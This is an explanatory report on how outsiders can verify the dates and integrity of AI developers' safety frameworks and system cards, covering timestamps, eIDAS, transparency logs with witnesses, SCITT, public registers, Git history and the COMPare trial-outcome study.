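Suppose a developer states in version 2 of its framework that it will add safeguards before releasing any model that completes more than 20 per cent of its network-attack tests. The developer signs and publishes the framework on 2 March. In June a new model scores 35 per cent, and someone changes the 20 in the file to 50. The digest of the original file is D20, and the digest of the edited file is D50.

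A reader who wrote down D20 in March will notice the change as soon as she hashes the new file. To find out what changed, she needs her own copy of the old PDF or someone else's copy whose digest is D20.

The developer has timestamp tokens dated 2 March for D20 and its signature, and tokens dated 9 June for D50 and its signature. The March tokens show that the text with 20 existed by 2 March and that someone had signed it with the developer's key by then. If the first page of D20 is marked "Version 2, in force from 2 March", the developer will find it very hard to claim that version 2 always contained 50.

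The June tokens show that the text with the threshold of 50 existed by 9 June, but the developer might have drafted it in February, so they do not prove that the developer raised the threshold after seeing the score. A checker could fairly find the sequence suspicious, especially if the developer can produce no earlier trace of the 50, but she would need emails, drafts or a witness to prove that the score came first.

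Suppose the developer had signed and timestamped both texts on 2 March but published only the one with 20. In June it could present the other with a genuine March timestamp. Todd gives a similar example, in which someone timestamps two conflicting chat logs and later reveals the convenient one. Neither the signature nor the timestamp would show which text was in force. A reader's copy of the March page would help, and so would a public log where each version has to appear.

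An OpenTimestamps proof supports the same conclusions with a wider margin of error. Suppose the test finished at noon on 9 June and the proof for D50 leads to a block dated 11:00. The block's time could be off by a few hours, so the checker cannot tell whether the new threshold existed before the test finished. A timestamp token from 11:00, accurate to one second, would show that it did, though the developer could still have seen partial scores by then.

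Casatta (2016), who helped develop OpenTimestamps, told a Bitcoin workshop that a timestamp proves only that a message existed before some point in time. The text may be years older than the timestamp. A timestamp also does not show that anyone published the text, since a company can timestamp a document and never release it. Todd points out that fraudsters could spend two years making valid timestamps for things the public never saw. The timestamp tokens therefore cannot show whether the developer met California's 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework. They also cannot show whether staff followed the framework, even if it was published.

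The stamp also does not show who wrote the text. Anyone with a copy can stamp it, and RFC 3161 forbids the authority from naming the requester in the token. This helps checkers, because a reporter can stamp a framework on the day she downloads it without asking the developer. Sceptics could still accuse her of inventing the file, but she would have had to forge it before she knew there would be a dispute, as Todd argues about archived web pages.

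### Establishing an earliest date

A timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain date, so two timestamps cannot establish which of two things came first. Suppose a developer timestamps a test's threshold on 2 March and its results on 5 March. The developer could have run the test in February, chosen a threshold to suit the score, and waited until 5 March to timestamp the results. To rule this out, a checker needs to know the earliest date the test could have been run.

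Quoting a recent value that nobody could have predicted sets an earliest date for a file, because the file must be newer than the value. Suitable values include the digest of a Bitcoin block header and the output of a randomness beacon, a public service that regularly publishes new random numbers. For example, the digest of block 358,391 ends in 75a2319. Nobody could have known the whole digest before the block appeared on 28 May 2015, so any file that quotes it in full dates from then or later. If the file also has a timestamp from 1 June 2015, its final version must date from between those two days, allowing for clock errors.

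In symbols, if the value appeared at time *b* and the timestamp gives time *s*, then

*b* ≤ time of the finished file ≤ *s*.

This applies to the finished file, not to everything in it. A developer could add a beacon value from 3 March to test results from February. The value shows that the test was run after the value was published only if it affects the test itself. For example, an outside evaluator could wait until the developer has timestamped its threshold, then use the next beacon value to pick questions from a pool that the developer has never seen.

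Quoting a recent beacon value in a signed statement is simpler. If a developer signs a statement that it has completed the yearly review that California requires, and includes that day's beacon value, a checker can tell that the developer did not sign the statement months in advance. The checker must still rely on the developer's word that the review took place.

### What European law presumes

Under the European Union's eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identification and trust services, providers that national authorities supervise can issue "qualified" timestamps. A court must presume that the date and time on a qualified timestamp are accurate and that the data it covers have not changed, so someone who disputes the date would normally have to produce evidence against it.

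OpenTimestamps proofs and ordinary tokens get no such presumption. A court cannot refuse to consider one solely because it is electronic or unqualified, but the party relying on it will have to persuade the court that it works, probably with an expert witness.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) sets technical standards for qualified timestamps. It calls for the RFC 3161 protocol over a secure web connection, approved hash functions, and certified hardware to hold the signing key. Providers must also scan their networks for vulnerabilities every quarter and commission a simulated attack every year. Supervisors should presume that a provider meeting these standards complies with the relevant parts of eIDAS. Providers can also show compliance in other ways.

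Amendments in 2024 added qualified electronic ledgers, which are lists of records in a fixed order. Courts must presume that the records in a qualified ledger are unaltered and in a unique and accurate chronological order, but the presumption does not cover their dates. Such a ledger could therefore establish that version 2 of a framework came before version 3 without establishing when either appeared.

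The ledger rules are still new. The Commission's technical rules date from December 2025, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law. CEN (2026), a European standards body, issued a specification in April 2026 that covers both centralised and distributed ledgers. Bitcoin does not count as a qualified ledger, because eIDAS requires that one or more qualified providers create and manage such a ledger.

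For authorship, the nearest equivalent is a qualified electronic seal, an organisation's version of a signature. It carries a presumption that the data are intact and came from the stated source. None of these presumptions covers whether the contents are true. A European court could presume that a framework with a 20 per cent threshold existed on 2 March, but would still need other evidence that the developer applied it. eIDAS would not bind a California court hearing a case under SB 53.

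### Stolen keys and expired certificates

Once a developer discovers that someone has stolen its private key, it should have the certificate authority revoke its certificate, which publicly marks the certificate as invalid from a given date. Without timestamps, a checker would then have to doubt every signature made with that key, because the thief could put any date on a forgery.

A timestamp on the signature solves most of this problem. According to Adams and colleagues, the timestamp must fall within the certificate's period of validity and before any revocation. A signature timestamped on 2 March therefore remains valid if the certificate is revoked on 1 August. A timestamp from 30 July would be less convincing, since a company may take days or weeks to notice that its signing key has been stolen.

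Todd notes that someone who steals a signing key could issue a backdated revocation to discredit genuine signatures. A developer might also try this to disown a promise in its March framework, by announcing in August that its key had leaked in February. The checker should ask when the revocation notice first appeared and whether the developer objected to the framework at the time.

Certificates also expire, usually within a few years. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (2025), a European standard for timestamp providers, points out that certificate authorities do not have to maintain revocation information for expired certificates. In 2035 a checker may be unable to find out whether a certificate from 2026 was valid when the developer used it. While the revocation records are still available, the developer should save them with the signature and its timestamp.

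The theft of a timestamp authority's key is worse, because the thief can issue tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any token from that key on its own. The authority's log may help separate real tokens from forged ones, and the theft would not affect tokens from a different authority. If an authority retires a key, the key's old tokens remain valid as long as the authority gives the reason when it revokes the certificate, but if it omits the reason, checkers must treat every token from that key as invalid.

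### Ageing hash functions and renewal

In 2001, Adams and colleagues gave SHA-1 and MD5 as examples of hash functions, but researchers can now produce two files with the same digest under either one. An outsider would still struggle to replace an existing document, because the replacement would have to match a digest the outsider did not choose. A dishonest developer, however, could prepare the 20 per cent and 50 per cent frameworks together so that they shared a digest, stamp and publish one, and substitute the other later. The signature and the token would be valid for both. Nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256, but a framework may still matter decades from now, and a method could be found by then.

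An archive can renew old evidence by adding a new timestamp while the evidence is still sound. The standard format for this is the evidence record (RFC 4998). *ERS* (Gondrom, 2007) describes how one timestamp can cover a group of documents when it is applied to the root of a Merkle tree, so an archive can later delete one document without invalidating the proof for the others.

*Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Brandner and Hunter, 2004), an early draft of the standard, distinguishes a simple renewal from a more complex one. In the simple renewal, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp for it. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord*, the manual for a widely used cryptography library, recommends this when the old timestamp or its signature algorithm is weakening. If the hash function is weakening, the archive must use the complex renewal, in which it hashes the original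 documents again with a stronger function, together with the old timestamps, and gets a timestamp for the new root. Someone who kept only the documents' digests cannot perform this renewal.

An archive holding the framework of 2 March 2026 might renew its timestamp in 2034, before the authority's certificate expires, then rehash and timestamp everything again in 2045 if SHA-256 begins to look weak. A checker in 2050 would start with the newest timestamp and work backwards. The 2045 stamp would show that the 2034 evidence existed while SHA-256 was still safe, and the 2034 stamp would show that the original token existed while its key was still good. A developer can handle the renewals itself or pay an archiving service. Under eIDAS, documents in a qualified archive have a legal presumption of integrity and origin for as long as the provider preserves them.

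Under an IETF draft of the standard, each renewal must happen before the old mechanism fails. If the archive waits until forgers can break SHA-256, a new stamp will show only that the old evidence existed on the day of the renewal, and somebody could have forged it by then.

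## Recording documents in an append-only public log

A public log makes it much harder for a developer to timestamp two conflicting versions of its safety framework and decide later which one to show. The developer adds each version to the log upon publication, and nobody can remove or alter an entry without leaving evidence. The log also puts the versions in order and gives readers a single place to look for them. If readers accept only versions in the log, the developer gains nothing by timestamping a second version in March and keeping it private until June.

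In *Modern Transparency Logs*, Filippo Valsorda poses three questions for anyone designing a log: what the entries are, who can add them and who monitors them. Entries can be very small. In a log of software packages, Valsorda writes, an entry can consist of a package's name, version and digest. A log of safety documents could similarly record the developer's name and each document's title, version, effective date and digest.

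### How a document enters the log

The developer signs the framework and submits it to the log. The log operator checks the signature against the keys it accepts, so that strangers cannot fill the log with junk or with frameworks the developer never wrote. The operator then adds the framework to the end of the list, recomputes the root of the Merkle tree over all the entries and publishes a signed log state. The log state contains the number of entries, the root, the time and the operator's signature. Anyone who keeps a copy can later use it to show whether the operator has changed or removed any of those entries.

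People other than the developer can also submit documents if the log's rules allow it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can submit a certificate if it traces back to an authority the log recognises. Under a similar rule for AI documents, a journalist who downloaded a signed framework and could not find it in the log could submit it herself. The developer's signature would show the log's operator that the document was genuine. This would not work for an unsigned document, because the operator could not tell who had written it.

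Adding an entry to a log may take some time. In the certificate system, the operator immediately replies with a signed timestamp, which amounts to a promise to add the certificate. If the certificate never appears in the log, the timestamp is evidence that the operator broke that promise.

### An eight-entry log, worked by hand

Suppose a small log holds eight entries from one developer, in order of arrival:

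1. Safety framework, version 1
2. System card for a first model
3. Safety framework, version 2, with a threshold of 20 per cent
4. Evaluation results for the first model
5. Incident report
6. System card for a second model
7. Safety framework, version 3, with a threshold of 50 per cent
8. Evaluation results for the second model

Their digests are h1 to h8, and H and "+" mean the same as in the earlier four-record tree.

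```
                           R8 = H(r + s)
                  /                          \
          r = H(m + n)                    s = H(o + p)
          /          \                    /          \
  m = H(h1 + h2)  n = H(h3 + h4)  o = H(h5 + h6)  p = H(h7 + h8)
     /    \          /    \          /    \          /    \
    h1    h2        h3    h4        h5    h6        h7    h8
```

A reader has the PDF of entry 3 and the signed root R8, and wants to confirm that the PDF is in the log. The operator sends her an inclusion proof consisting of three digests: h4, m and s. She hashes the PDF to get h3 and works her way up the tree:

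```
n  = H(h3 + h4)
r  = H(m + n)
R8 = H(r + s)
```

If the last result matches the signed root, the PDF is in the log. The proof also confirms the PDF's position, because the result matches only if she joins the digests in the right order.

Suppose she also kept the signed log state from the end of March, when the log had only four entries and its root, R4, was the digest marked r in the diagram. She wants to know whether the present log still begins with the same four entries. The operator sends her a consistency proof, which here is just the digest s. She computes H(R4 + s) and compares the result with R8.

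The proof is longer if the old log did not fill a complete branch of the tree. With six entries, the root was H(r + o). The operator would send r, o and p. She would rebuild the old root from r and o, then compute s = H(o + p) and R8 = H(r + s). Both roots must match the signed ones.

Suppose the operator wants to help the developer and changes the 20 in entry 3 to 50. This changes h3, and therefore n, r and the final root. The operator can sign the new root and give every new reader a valid inclusion proof for the altered text. But the reader who kept R4 will ask for a consistency proof. To provide one, the operator would need a digest that, joined to R4, hashes to the new root, and nobody knows how to find one. Without a valid proof, the reader can conclude that the operator has rewritten something in the first four entries.

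Real logs mark documents and pairs of digests differently before hashing them. Laurie and colleagues put a byte with the value 0 in front of each document and a byte with the value 1 in front of each pair of digests. Without these bytes, someone could present the 64 bytes of h1 + h2 as a document, because they would hash to m and a proof starting from m would pass.

### The size of the proofs

An inclusion proof for a log of *n* entries contains at most log₂ *n* digests, rounded up, so the maximum grows by one digest each time the log doubles in size. A SHA-256 digest is 32 bytes, so an inclusion proof for a log of a million entries contains at most 20 digests, or 640 bytes. A consistency proof needs at most one more digest, for a total of 672 bytes.

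A simple chain, in which each entry contains the digest of the previous one, protects old entries just as well. But a reader would have to go through every entry in between to connect entry 3 with entry 1,000,000. Either design would be manageable for the few thousand safety documents that AI companies might publish in a decade.

### Split histories and witnesses

Consistency proofs do not stop a dishonest operator from keeping two trees. The operator could show the regulator a tree in which version 2 of the framework has a threshold of 20 per cent, and show journalists another in which the threshold is 50 per cent. Every proof that either reader requests will pass, because each tree is consistent with itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their checks in this way, and conclude that readers have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

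Readers can detect whether the operator has shown them conflicting histories by comparing their log states. Timestamps would not reveal this, since the operator can have both roots stamped. If the regulator and a journalist each hold a signed state for eight entries and the roots differ, the two signatures prove to anyone that the operator signed incompatible histories. If the states have different sizes, either reader can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the operator cannot produce if the histories conflict.

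Few readers will compare log states, so a log can have witnesses do it routinely. A witness stores the size and root of the last state it countersigned, and it countersigns a new state only if the operator sends a valid consistency proof from the old one. It doesn't need to read the documents, so the work is light and one server could probably handle many logs. The reader's software rejects any log state without enough witness signatures.

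A post on logging, *building a transparent keyserver*, compares a log without such a defence to "just a complicated signature algorithm". It suggests that readers are safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the operator. This is a little optimistic, because the operator may need fewer accomplices than that. Suppose there are *n* witnesses and readers require *k* signatures. Two conflicting histories need 2*k* signatures in total. An honest witness will sign only one history, while a dishonest witness will sign both, so with *d* dishonest witnesses the operator can collect at most *n* + *d* signatures. It can therefore maintain two histories if

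*d* ≥ 2*k* − *n*.

With five witnesses and three required signatures, the operator needs only one dishonest witness to get two conflicting histories accepted. The operator shows one history to two honest witnesses and the other to the remaining two, and the dishonest witness signs both, giving each history three signatures. If readers require four signatures, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but readers cannot accept a new log state while two witnesses are offline. A log for AI documents might recruit universities, newspapers and rival developers as witnesses, since they would have little reason to help the operator cheat.

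### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency has used this kind of log for website certificates for more than a decade. Engineers developed it in response to a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. In August 2011, someone used a fraudulent certificate for google.com to intercept users' traffic in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the breach for more than a month, according to Ben Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*. Investigators found at least 531 fraudulent certificates, but the full number may never be known because DigiNotar had no record of some of them. A public log would have given outsiders a list independent of the company's files.

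Several independent organisations now run certificate logs, including the web security and services company Cloudflare. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. A certificate authority can still issue a bad certificate, but to get those browsers to accept it, the authority has to log it where the website's owner can find it.

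No software enforces logging for AI documents the way browsers do for web certificates. A PDF reader will open a system card whether or not anyone has logged it. Someone else would have to require logging, such as a hospital writing it into its contracts with AI suppliers or a legislature adding it to a law such as SB 53. Without such a requirement, a developer could log only the documents that make it look good.

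### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Logging is also of little use if nobody reads the log. Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the numerical addresses of websites. Someone with a false certificate for 1.1.1.1 might be able to impersonate the service if they could intercept a user's traffic and the user's device trusted the issuer. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for this address without Cloudflare's permission and submitted them to the public logs. Fina said it had been running internal tests and had entered the IP addresses incorrectly.

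The first public report appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after Fina issued the first certificate. Cloudflare gives the dates of issue rather than the dates of logging, so the certificate may not have been in the logs for exactly that long. But authorities often log a preliminary version, called a precertificate, before issuing the certificate itself, and Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, identified three of Fina's entries as precertificates.

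Fina revoked five of the 12 certificates within about half an hour and another four within six weeks. The remaining three, the oldest dating from 24 May, were still valid when Zhang wrote to a Mozilla security mailing list on 3 September. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Mozilla, Apple and Android did not trust Fina by default, though Microsoft did.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice because, as well as running logs, it operates a monitor that warns customers about unauthorised certificates for their websites. By its own account, it "failed three times". The monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Even if it had, Cloudflare lacked filters good enough to pick out the suspicious certificates from the huge number of legitimate ones. And because the alerts were noisy, it had not turned them on for all its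 own domains. People also reported the problem through Cloudflare's vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both reports.

Cloudflare declared an incident about 70 minutes after its team noticed a post on a public mailing list. Microsoft was blocking the certificates it knew about that evening, and Fina revoked the last of them the next morning. Others on the Mozilla list also started checking Fina's certificates, and by the end of 4 September they had found one for an address assigned to Oracle, several for private network addresses and a few for names with spaces in them.

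Cloudflare considers the discovery lucky, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not require certificates to appear in a log. If Fina had not logged its test certificates, Cloudflare might never have learned of them.

A log of AI documents would be much easier to monitor. If a dozen developers each published 50 documents a year, a monitor would have 600 entries a year to read. Software can fetch the new entries, recompute the root and check the signatures, but a person still has to notice if version 3 of a framework is weaker than version 2. The monitor should also compare the log with the developers' websites. A framework that is online but missing from the log suggests the developer is skipping entries. If a framework is in the log but not online, the developer may not have met its duty to publish.

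### SCITT, a log for any signed statement

Certificate logs accept only certificates. In June 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), uses software examples, such as test results and lists of a program's components, but the design can handle other kinds of statement.

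The basic unit of the log is the signed statement, which consists of the content, the issuer's name, the subject's name and the issuer's signature. For a safety framework, the issuer would be the developer and the subject might be "safety framework". Each new version would be logged under the same two names, so a reader could find every version. If the content is too large or sensitive to send to the log, the issuer can sign and submit a digest of it instead. For a public framework it would be better to log the full text, because a lost document can't be recovered from its digest.

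The log operator accepts statements according to a registration policy. At a minimum, it must check the signature and the issuer's identity. It must also record the policy and any later changes in the log, and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks. A log for safety frameworks could require a version number and an effective date, and refuse a second "version 2". A developer with two conflicting texts of the same version would then have to choose which one to register.

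The operator must add the statement to the log before issuing a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof. The timestamp in the certificate system, by contrast, is only a promise to add the entry later. A reader can check the receipt offline. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, the log has eight entries and the proof contains three digests, as in the tree above. To avoid depending on a single operator, an issuer can register the same statement with several logs and attach all the receipts.

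Birkholz and colleagues write, "Transparency does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable." A receipt shows that the issuer made the statement, which may still be false. Issuers may also register some statements and withhold others, so Birkholz and colleagues advise readers to reject any statement that has no receipt from a log they trust. This gives a developer a reason to register documents it wants people to rely on, but not a failed safety test it would rather keep secret. Legal liability and damage to reputation are outside the scope of the design.

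Statements may enter the log in a different order from the one in which the issuer signed them, unless the log's policy guarantees otherwise. A developer could sign version 3 of a safety document before version 2 but register version 2 first. If someone steals the log operator's key, the operator can roll the log back to a point before the theft and start issuing receipts with a new key. Developers would probably have to re-register anything they had logged after that point. Readers who had kept their own copies of the log could check that the operator did not use the rollback to drop an awkward entry.

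### A proposed register for AI governance

SCITT does not specify what a record about an AI system should contain. *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Lawrence Reilly, August 2026) proposes a format for organisations that use AI, such as a company with a customer-service chatbot. The organisation would record each system's purpose, underlying model and degree of human oversight in an append-only register. It could hide more sensitive fields and reveal them individually to an auditor or customer. To correct an entry, it would add a revision and leave the original in place.

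Further entries would record what happens to the system, including evaluations, incidents and suspensions. An evaluation entry contains the outcome and the digest of the report. The register's operator must publish a signed state at least once a day, and immediately after an incident or suspension. The operator must also have the state timestamped daily and deposit a copy with an independent archive. If a checker's software cannot confirm this outside evidence, it must not report the record as verified, because the dates would then depend on trusting the organisation.

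In Reilly's worked example, a support chatbot shows draft replies to the wrong customer for four hours. The company logs the incident, suspends the chatbot and publishes the new state of the register. A year later, the company could not easily claim that it had reported the problem a week earlier than it did, because the register's timestamped states from that earlier week would not include the report.

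Parts of Reilly's proposal would suit AI developers, particularly the entries for evaluations and incidents, but it has no record type for a safety framework or a system card. It is also at a very early stage. RFC 9943 has IETF consensus, whereas Reilly's document is an individual draft without IETF endorsement. It expires on 17 February 2027, and the IETF warns readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress. Reilly relies on seven of his own drafts for other parts of the system, including the method of anchoring. He names no AI developer that has adopted the format, and the company in his example is fictional. A developer that wanted to start logging now would do better to use SCITT and borrow Reilly's ideas about which fields to include. He designed his records so that a SCITT log could carry them.

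### Completeness attestations

An inclusion proof is no help in finding a document that nobody submitted. For this problem Reilly proposes a completeness attestation, a regular signed statement of what the register is supposed to cover. It has to give:

- the scope, such as which companies and departments it includes;
- how the organisation looked for systems within that scope;
- the period it covers;
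- any gaps the organisation knows about;
- the number of active systems in the register, and the log state this number refers to;
- the role of the person responsible for the attestation.

Reilly recommends an attestation every quarter and requires one whenever the scope changes. The organisation might look for unregistered systems by checking its expenses or network traffic, or it might only ask its staff. Reilly allows it to rely on staff answers alone, but tells readers to treat them as weak evidence that the register is complete.

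An AI developer could likewise attest, for example, that the log contains all 31 evaluations of dangerous capabilities it ran between January and March. If a former employee later reveals a 32nd from that period, the developer has signed a false statement, which might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk. Without the attestation, the developer could say it had never promised to log every test.

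Reilly acknowledges that the attestation does not reveal the missing test. He suggests looking for it by comparing the register with independent evidence, such as payments to suppliers. For an AI developer, an auditor might check invoices from outside evaluators or records of the computing time the tests used. Journalists will rarely have access to either and would probably depend on a leak.

A developer could also protect itself by choosing a narrow scope. A scope of "all final evaluations" would leave out a test that the developer stopped halfway because the early results looked bad. A checker should therefore read the scope before the number, and compare the scope with the previous quarter's. If it has narrowed, the developer should have to explain why.

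Reilly admits that registers "cannot detect a determined liar", but they can show when the lie was recorded and who signed it. He thinks the most likely failure is that people will take a verified register as proof of a well-run system, so he asks software makers not to label the results "compliant", "approved" or "safe". A more accurate label would be "signed by this company, logged on 2 March, unchanged since".

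## Public registers, archives and independent change tracking

A log that stores only digests cannot restore a lost document, so someone other than the developer has to keep the document itself. If a developer takes a framework off its website, a reader who has only the digest can use it to check a copy from a former employee, but cannot recover the wording from it. Text rebuilt from press quotations would match the digest only if every character were right.

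Independent copies can go in government registers, web archives, public repositories that use Git version control, and research repositories that issue DOIs, the permanent identifiers that journals use for citations.

| Place | Who can add an entry | Who checks it | Do old versions stay visible? | What an entry proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | The provider, or a public body using the system | Officials check the provider's identity; the Act sets no routine check of the contents | The Act does not require it | An identified company made this declaration |
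| China's algorithm and generative AI filings | The provider | The internet regulator and its local offices | Dated lists do, but the full filings are not public | The regulator accepted a filing |
| UK algorithmic transparency records | The public body using the tool | A central government team, mainly for completeness | Update notes do; older text may be in a web archive | The body described its tool this way |
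| DOI repository | Anyone with an account | Staff, lightly or not at all | Yes, unless the repository withdraws them | The repository held this file by a certain date |
| Web archive | The archive, or anyone who asks it to save a page | Nobody | Yes, unless the archive withdraws them | The archive received this page from that address on that date |
| Public Git repository | The owner and people it authorises | The owner | Yes, unless the owner rewrites them | Little, unless an outsider has kept a copy |

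### Government registers

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in schools or to manage workers. According to the European Commission's *Article 71*, which includes the amendments of July 2026, providers enter the information and the Commission runs the database. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the database add that a provider must first prove its identity, and must also supply instructions for use and a declaration that the system conforms to the Act. Some biometric systems also need a certificate from an independent assessment body. But Article 71 does not require anyone to compare an entry with the system it describes.

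The European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists the database fields that providers must keep up to date. Neither text requires the database to show earlier wording. A provider could therefore change its description of a recruitment tool after a complaint, and later visitors might see only the new version.

Providers must register even if they consider their systems exempt from the high-risk rules. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reports that negotiators restored this duty in May 2026, but under the amended annex providers no longer have to give a short summary of their grounds for the exemption. Readers will see which legal condition a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks its system meets that condition. Under the article reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, entries on law enforcement, migration and border control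 go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open.

The database is also late. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported in July that it would probably open in the second half of 2027. The European Commission says the main duties for these systems now start on 2 December 2027. But Henning points out that the amendments did not change the separate article on registration, which could mean that companies had to register by 2 August 2026, about a year before the database is expected to open.

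China's regulator checks more and publishes less. Since 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion have had to file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, including a self-assessment of the algorithm. The Administration checks that the filing is complete and publishes a short entry with a number. Public generative AI services go through a more demanding procedure, in which local offices examine the provider's safety assessment and test the model's answers, largely for political content. The public lists give little more than the service, the provider and the filing number. A reader can confirm that a chatbot has completed its filing but cannot see what the officials tested or how the chatbot performed.

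The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard covers tools that public bodies use. With some exemptions, central government departments must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with people directly. The duty comes from government policy rather than a statute. The department writes the record, and a central team reviews it before publication but does not audit the tool. The government's website shows when a department updated a record, but readers usually have to look for the earlier text in a web archive.

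None of these registers is designed to hold an AI developer's safety framework or system card. New York's new register will cover the developers themselves. For now, independent copies of safety frameworks and system cards have to be kept elsewhere.

### DOI repositories and web archives

The physics laboratory CERN's repository, Zenodo, and the commercial service Figshare accept files from almost anyone and give each deposit a DOI. A revised file gets its own DOI, and the old version stays available. A developer could deposit each version of its framework for free on the day of release. A reader can deposit a copy too, but the developer might object on copyright grounds. If the repository then withdraws the file, the DOI usually leads to a page recording that the file once existed.

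If the checker trusts the repository, the deposit date is good evidence that the file existed by then. The author field is weak evidence of who wrote the file, because a depositor can enter any company's name. Depositing the developer's signature with the PDF solves this problem.

Web archives are more useful when the developer does not cooperate. Anyone can ask the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to save a public page. It fetches the page directly from the developer's server, so the copy is evidence of what the developer published, which a reader's own file cannot provide. But the Archive may miss text that loads only after a visitor clicks, can replay a page with images or scripts from a different day, and cannot reach documents that require a login. Website owners can also ask the Archive to exclude their pages, so a careful checker uses a second archive and keeps a local copy.

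### Dates and history in Git

OpenAI keeps its Model Spec in a public Git repository, and xAI has published the system prompts for its chatbot Grok the same way. Each saved change, or commit, contains an author's name, a message and two dates. Its identifier is a hash of this information, the files and the previous commit's identifier. Readers can see which sentences changed in each commit.

The dates come from the computer of the person making the commit, who can set them to anything. Suppose a developer adds a line to its chatbot's system prompt in June, telling it not to discuss a product recall. This command makes the commit appear to date from March:

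```
GIT_AUTHOR_DATE="2026-03-02T09:00:00Z" \
GIT_COMMITTER_DATE="2026-03-02T09:00:00Z" \
git commit -m "Adjust tone"
```

Signing the commit doesn't help, because the signer would simply be signing the false date.

The developer can also rewrite a repository's history. Suppose it has three commits, A, B and C, and B contains an embarrassing line. The developer makes a new version of B without the line, rebuilds C on top and tells GitHub to replace the old sequence. Visitors then see three ordinary commits with no trace of the line. The identifiers of B and C have changed, but only someone who knew the old ones would notice. GitHub also records when changes arrived, including forced replacements, but few readers look at that record, and the owner can delete the whole repository.

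An outsider can prevent most of this by copying the repository every day and timestamping the latest identifier. Because each identifier depends on the one before it, one timestamp covers the entire history up to that commit. (Many repositories still use SHA-1 for the identifiers, with added checks for known attacks, so it is safer to timestamp a SHA-256 digest of the whole copy as well.)

### Clinical trial registers and the COMPare project

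Medicine has used public registers for this purpose for much longer. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to register its outcomes, the measurements they will use to judge the treatment. The main one, such as deaths within a year, is called the primary outcome. If researchers could choose the primary outcome after seeing the data, they could pick whichever measurement happened to favour the treatment.

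Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in a protocol dated before the trial began. Only 29 trials had such a protocol publicly available, so for the others the team used the trial register, including earlier versions of any amended entry. If an article declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported.

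The articles correctly reported 76 per cent of the 97 primary outcomes and 55 per cent of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new. Discrepancies that needed a correction appeared in 58 of the 67 trials. The five journals that published them were all listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that the articles broke. The team did not assess whether the changes would have altered any trial's conclusion, and the sample was small, covering six weeks of five journals.

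The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters:

| Journal | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print a letter. The *BMJ* published its two letters as online comments and formally corrected one trial. *JAMA*'s editors replied that inaccurate registrations were more a matter for the people running the registers. The *New England Journal of Medicine* argued that any interested reader could compare the documents, which had taken the team one to seven hours per trial.

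The register let outsiders find the discrepancies but gave nobody the power to correct them. A register of AI evaluations would have the same limit. If a developer registered one test and reported another, a checker could show the switch, but the developer would still decide whether to amend its system card. The journals rejected most of the letters, which is a reason both to give an organization the power to require corrections and to publish discrepancies independently.

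Goldacre and colleagues put their coding sheets and correspondence online so that the trials' authors and editors could challenge their work. Feedback revealed two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. They also deposited the summary data on Figshare as *Additional file 2* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), with a DOI ending in "v1". Their letters covered only the discrepancies and did not speculate about motives, which is a good model for anyone writing to an AI developer.

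### Watchtower and Open Terms Archive

Developers routinely update their safety frameworks, and all twelve frameworks that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include a policy on updates. Outsiders follow the changes mainly by analysing the important ones and by automatically recording all of them.

The Midas Project runs Watchtower, a public dashboard that Gallagher describes as tracking both changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. The project's staff explain what a change means and, in disputed cases, ask the company for comment. For example, they have followed xAI's framework from a February 2025 draft, made up largely of placeholders, to a fuller version that August, six months after xAI's own deadline. This kind of analysis can pick out one weakened promise in a long document. But it depends on the staff's judgement and on their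 noticing the change, and the Midas Project campaigns for stronger rules, so readers have reason to check its findings against the old and new texts.

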